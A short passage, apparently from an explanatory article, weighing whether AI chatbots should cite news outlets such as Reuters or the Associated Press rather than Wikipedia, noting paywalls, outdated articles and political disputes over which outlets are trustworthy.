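News outlets have professional editors and publish under their own names. Checking the original report can also restore an attribution that Wikipedia or a chatbot left out. This is the best argument for the ADL's advice to cite Reuters. But many newspapers charge readers or block AI companies, and old articles often stay online without updates, as Copilot's answer about a 2006 vaccine trial showed.

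The choice of news outlets is as contested as the choice of encyclopedia. FDD classes Al Jazeera as state-aligned propaganda, while many journalists use it as a source on Gaza. In testimony to the US House Judiciary Committee, Schneider accused four kinds of company of spreading antisemitism, in this order: "politicized legacy media outlets, starting with the Associated Press", Wikipedia, search engines and AI systems. A chatbot that replaced Wikipedia with the Associated Press might still call Gaza "blockaded", and while the change would satisfy some of Wikipedia's critics, others would object to the new source.
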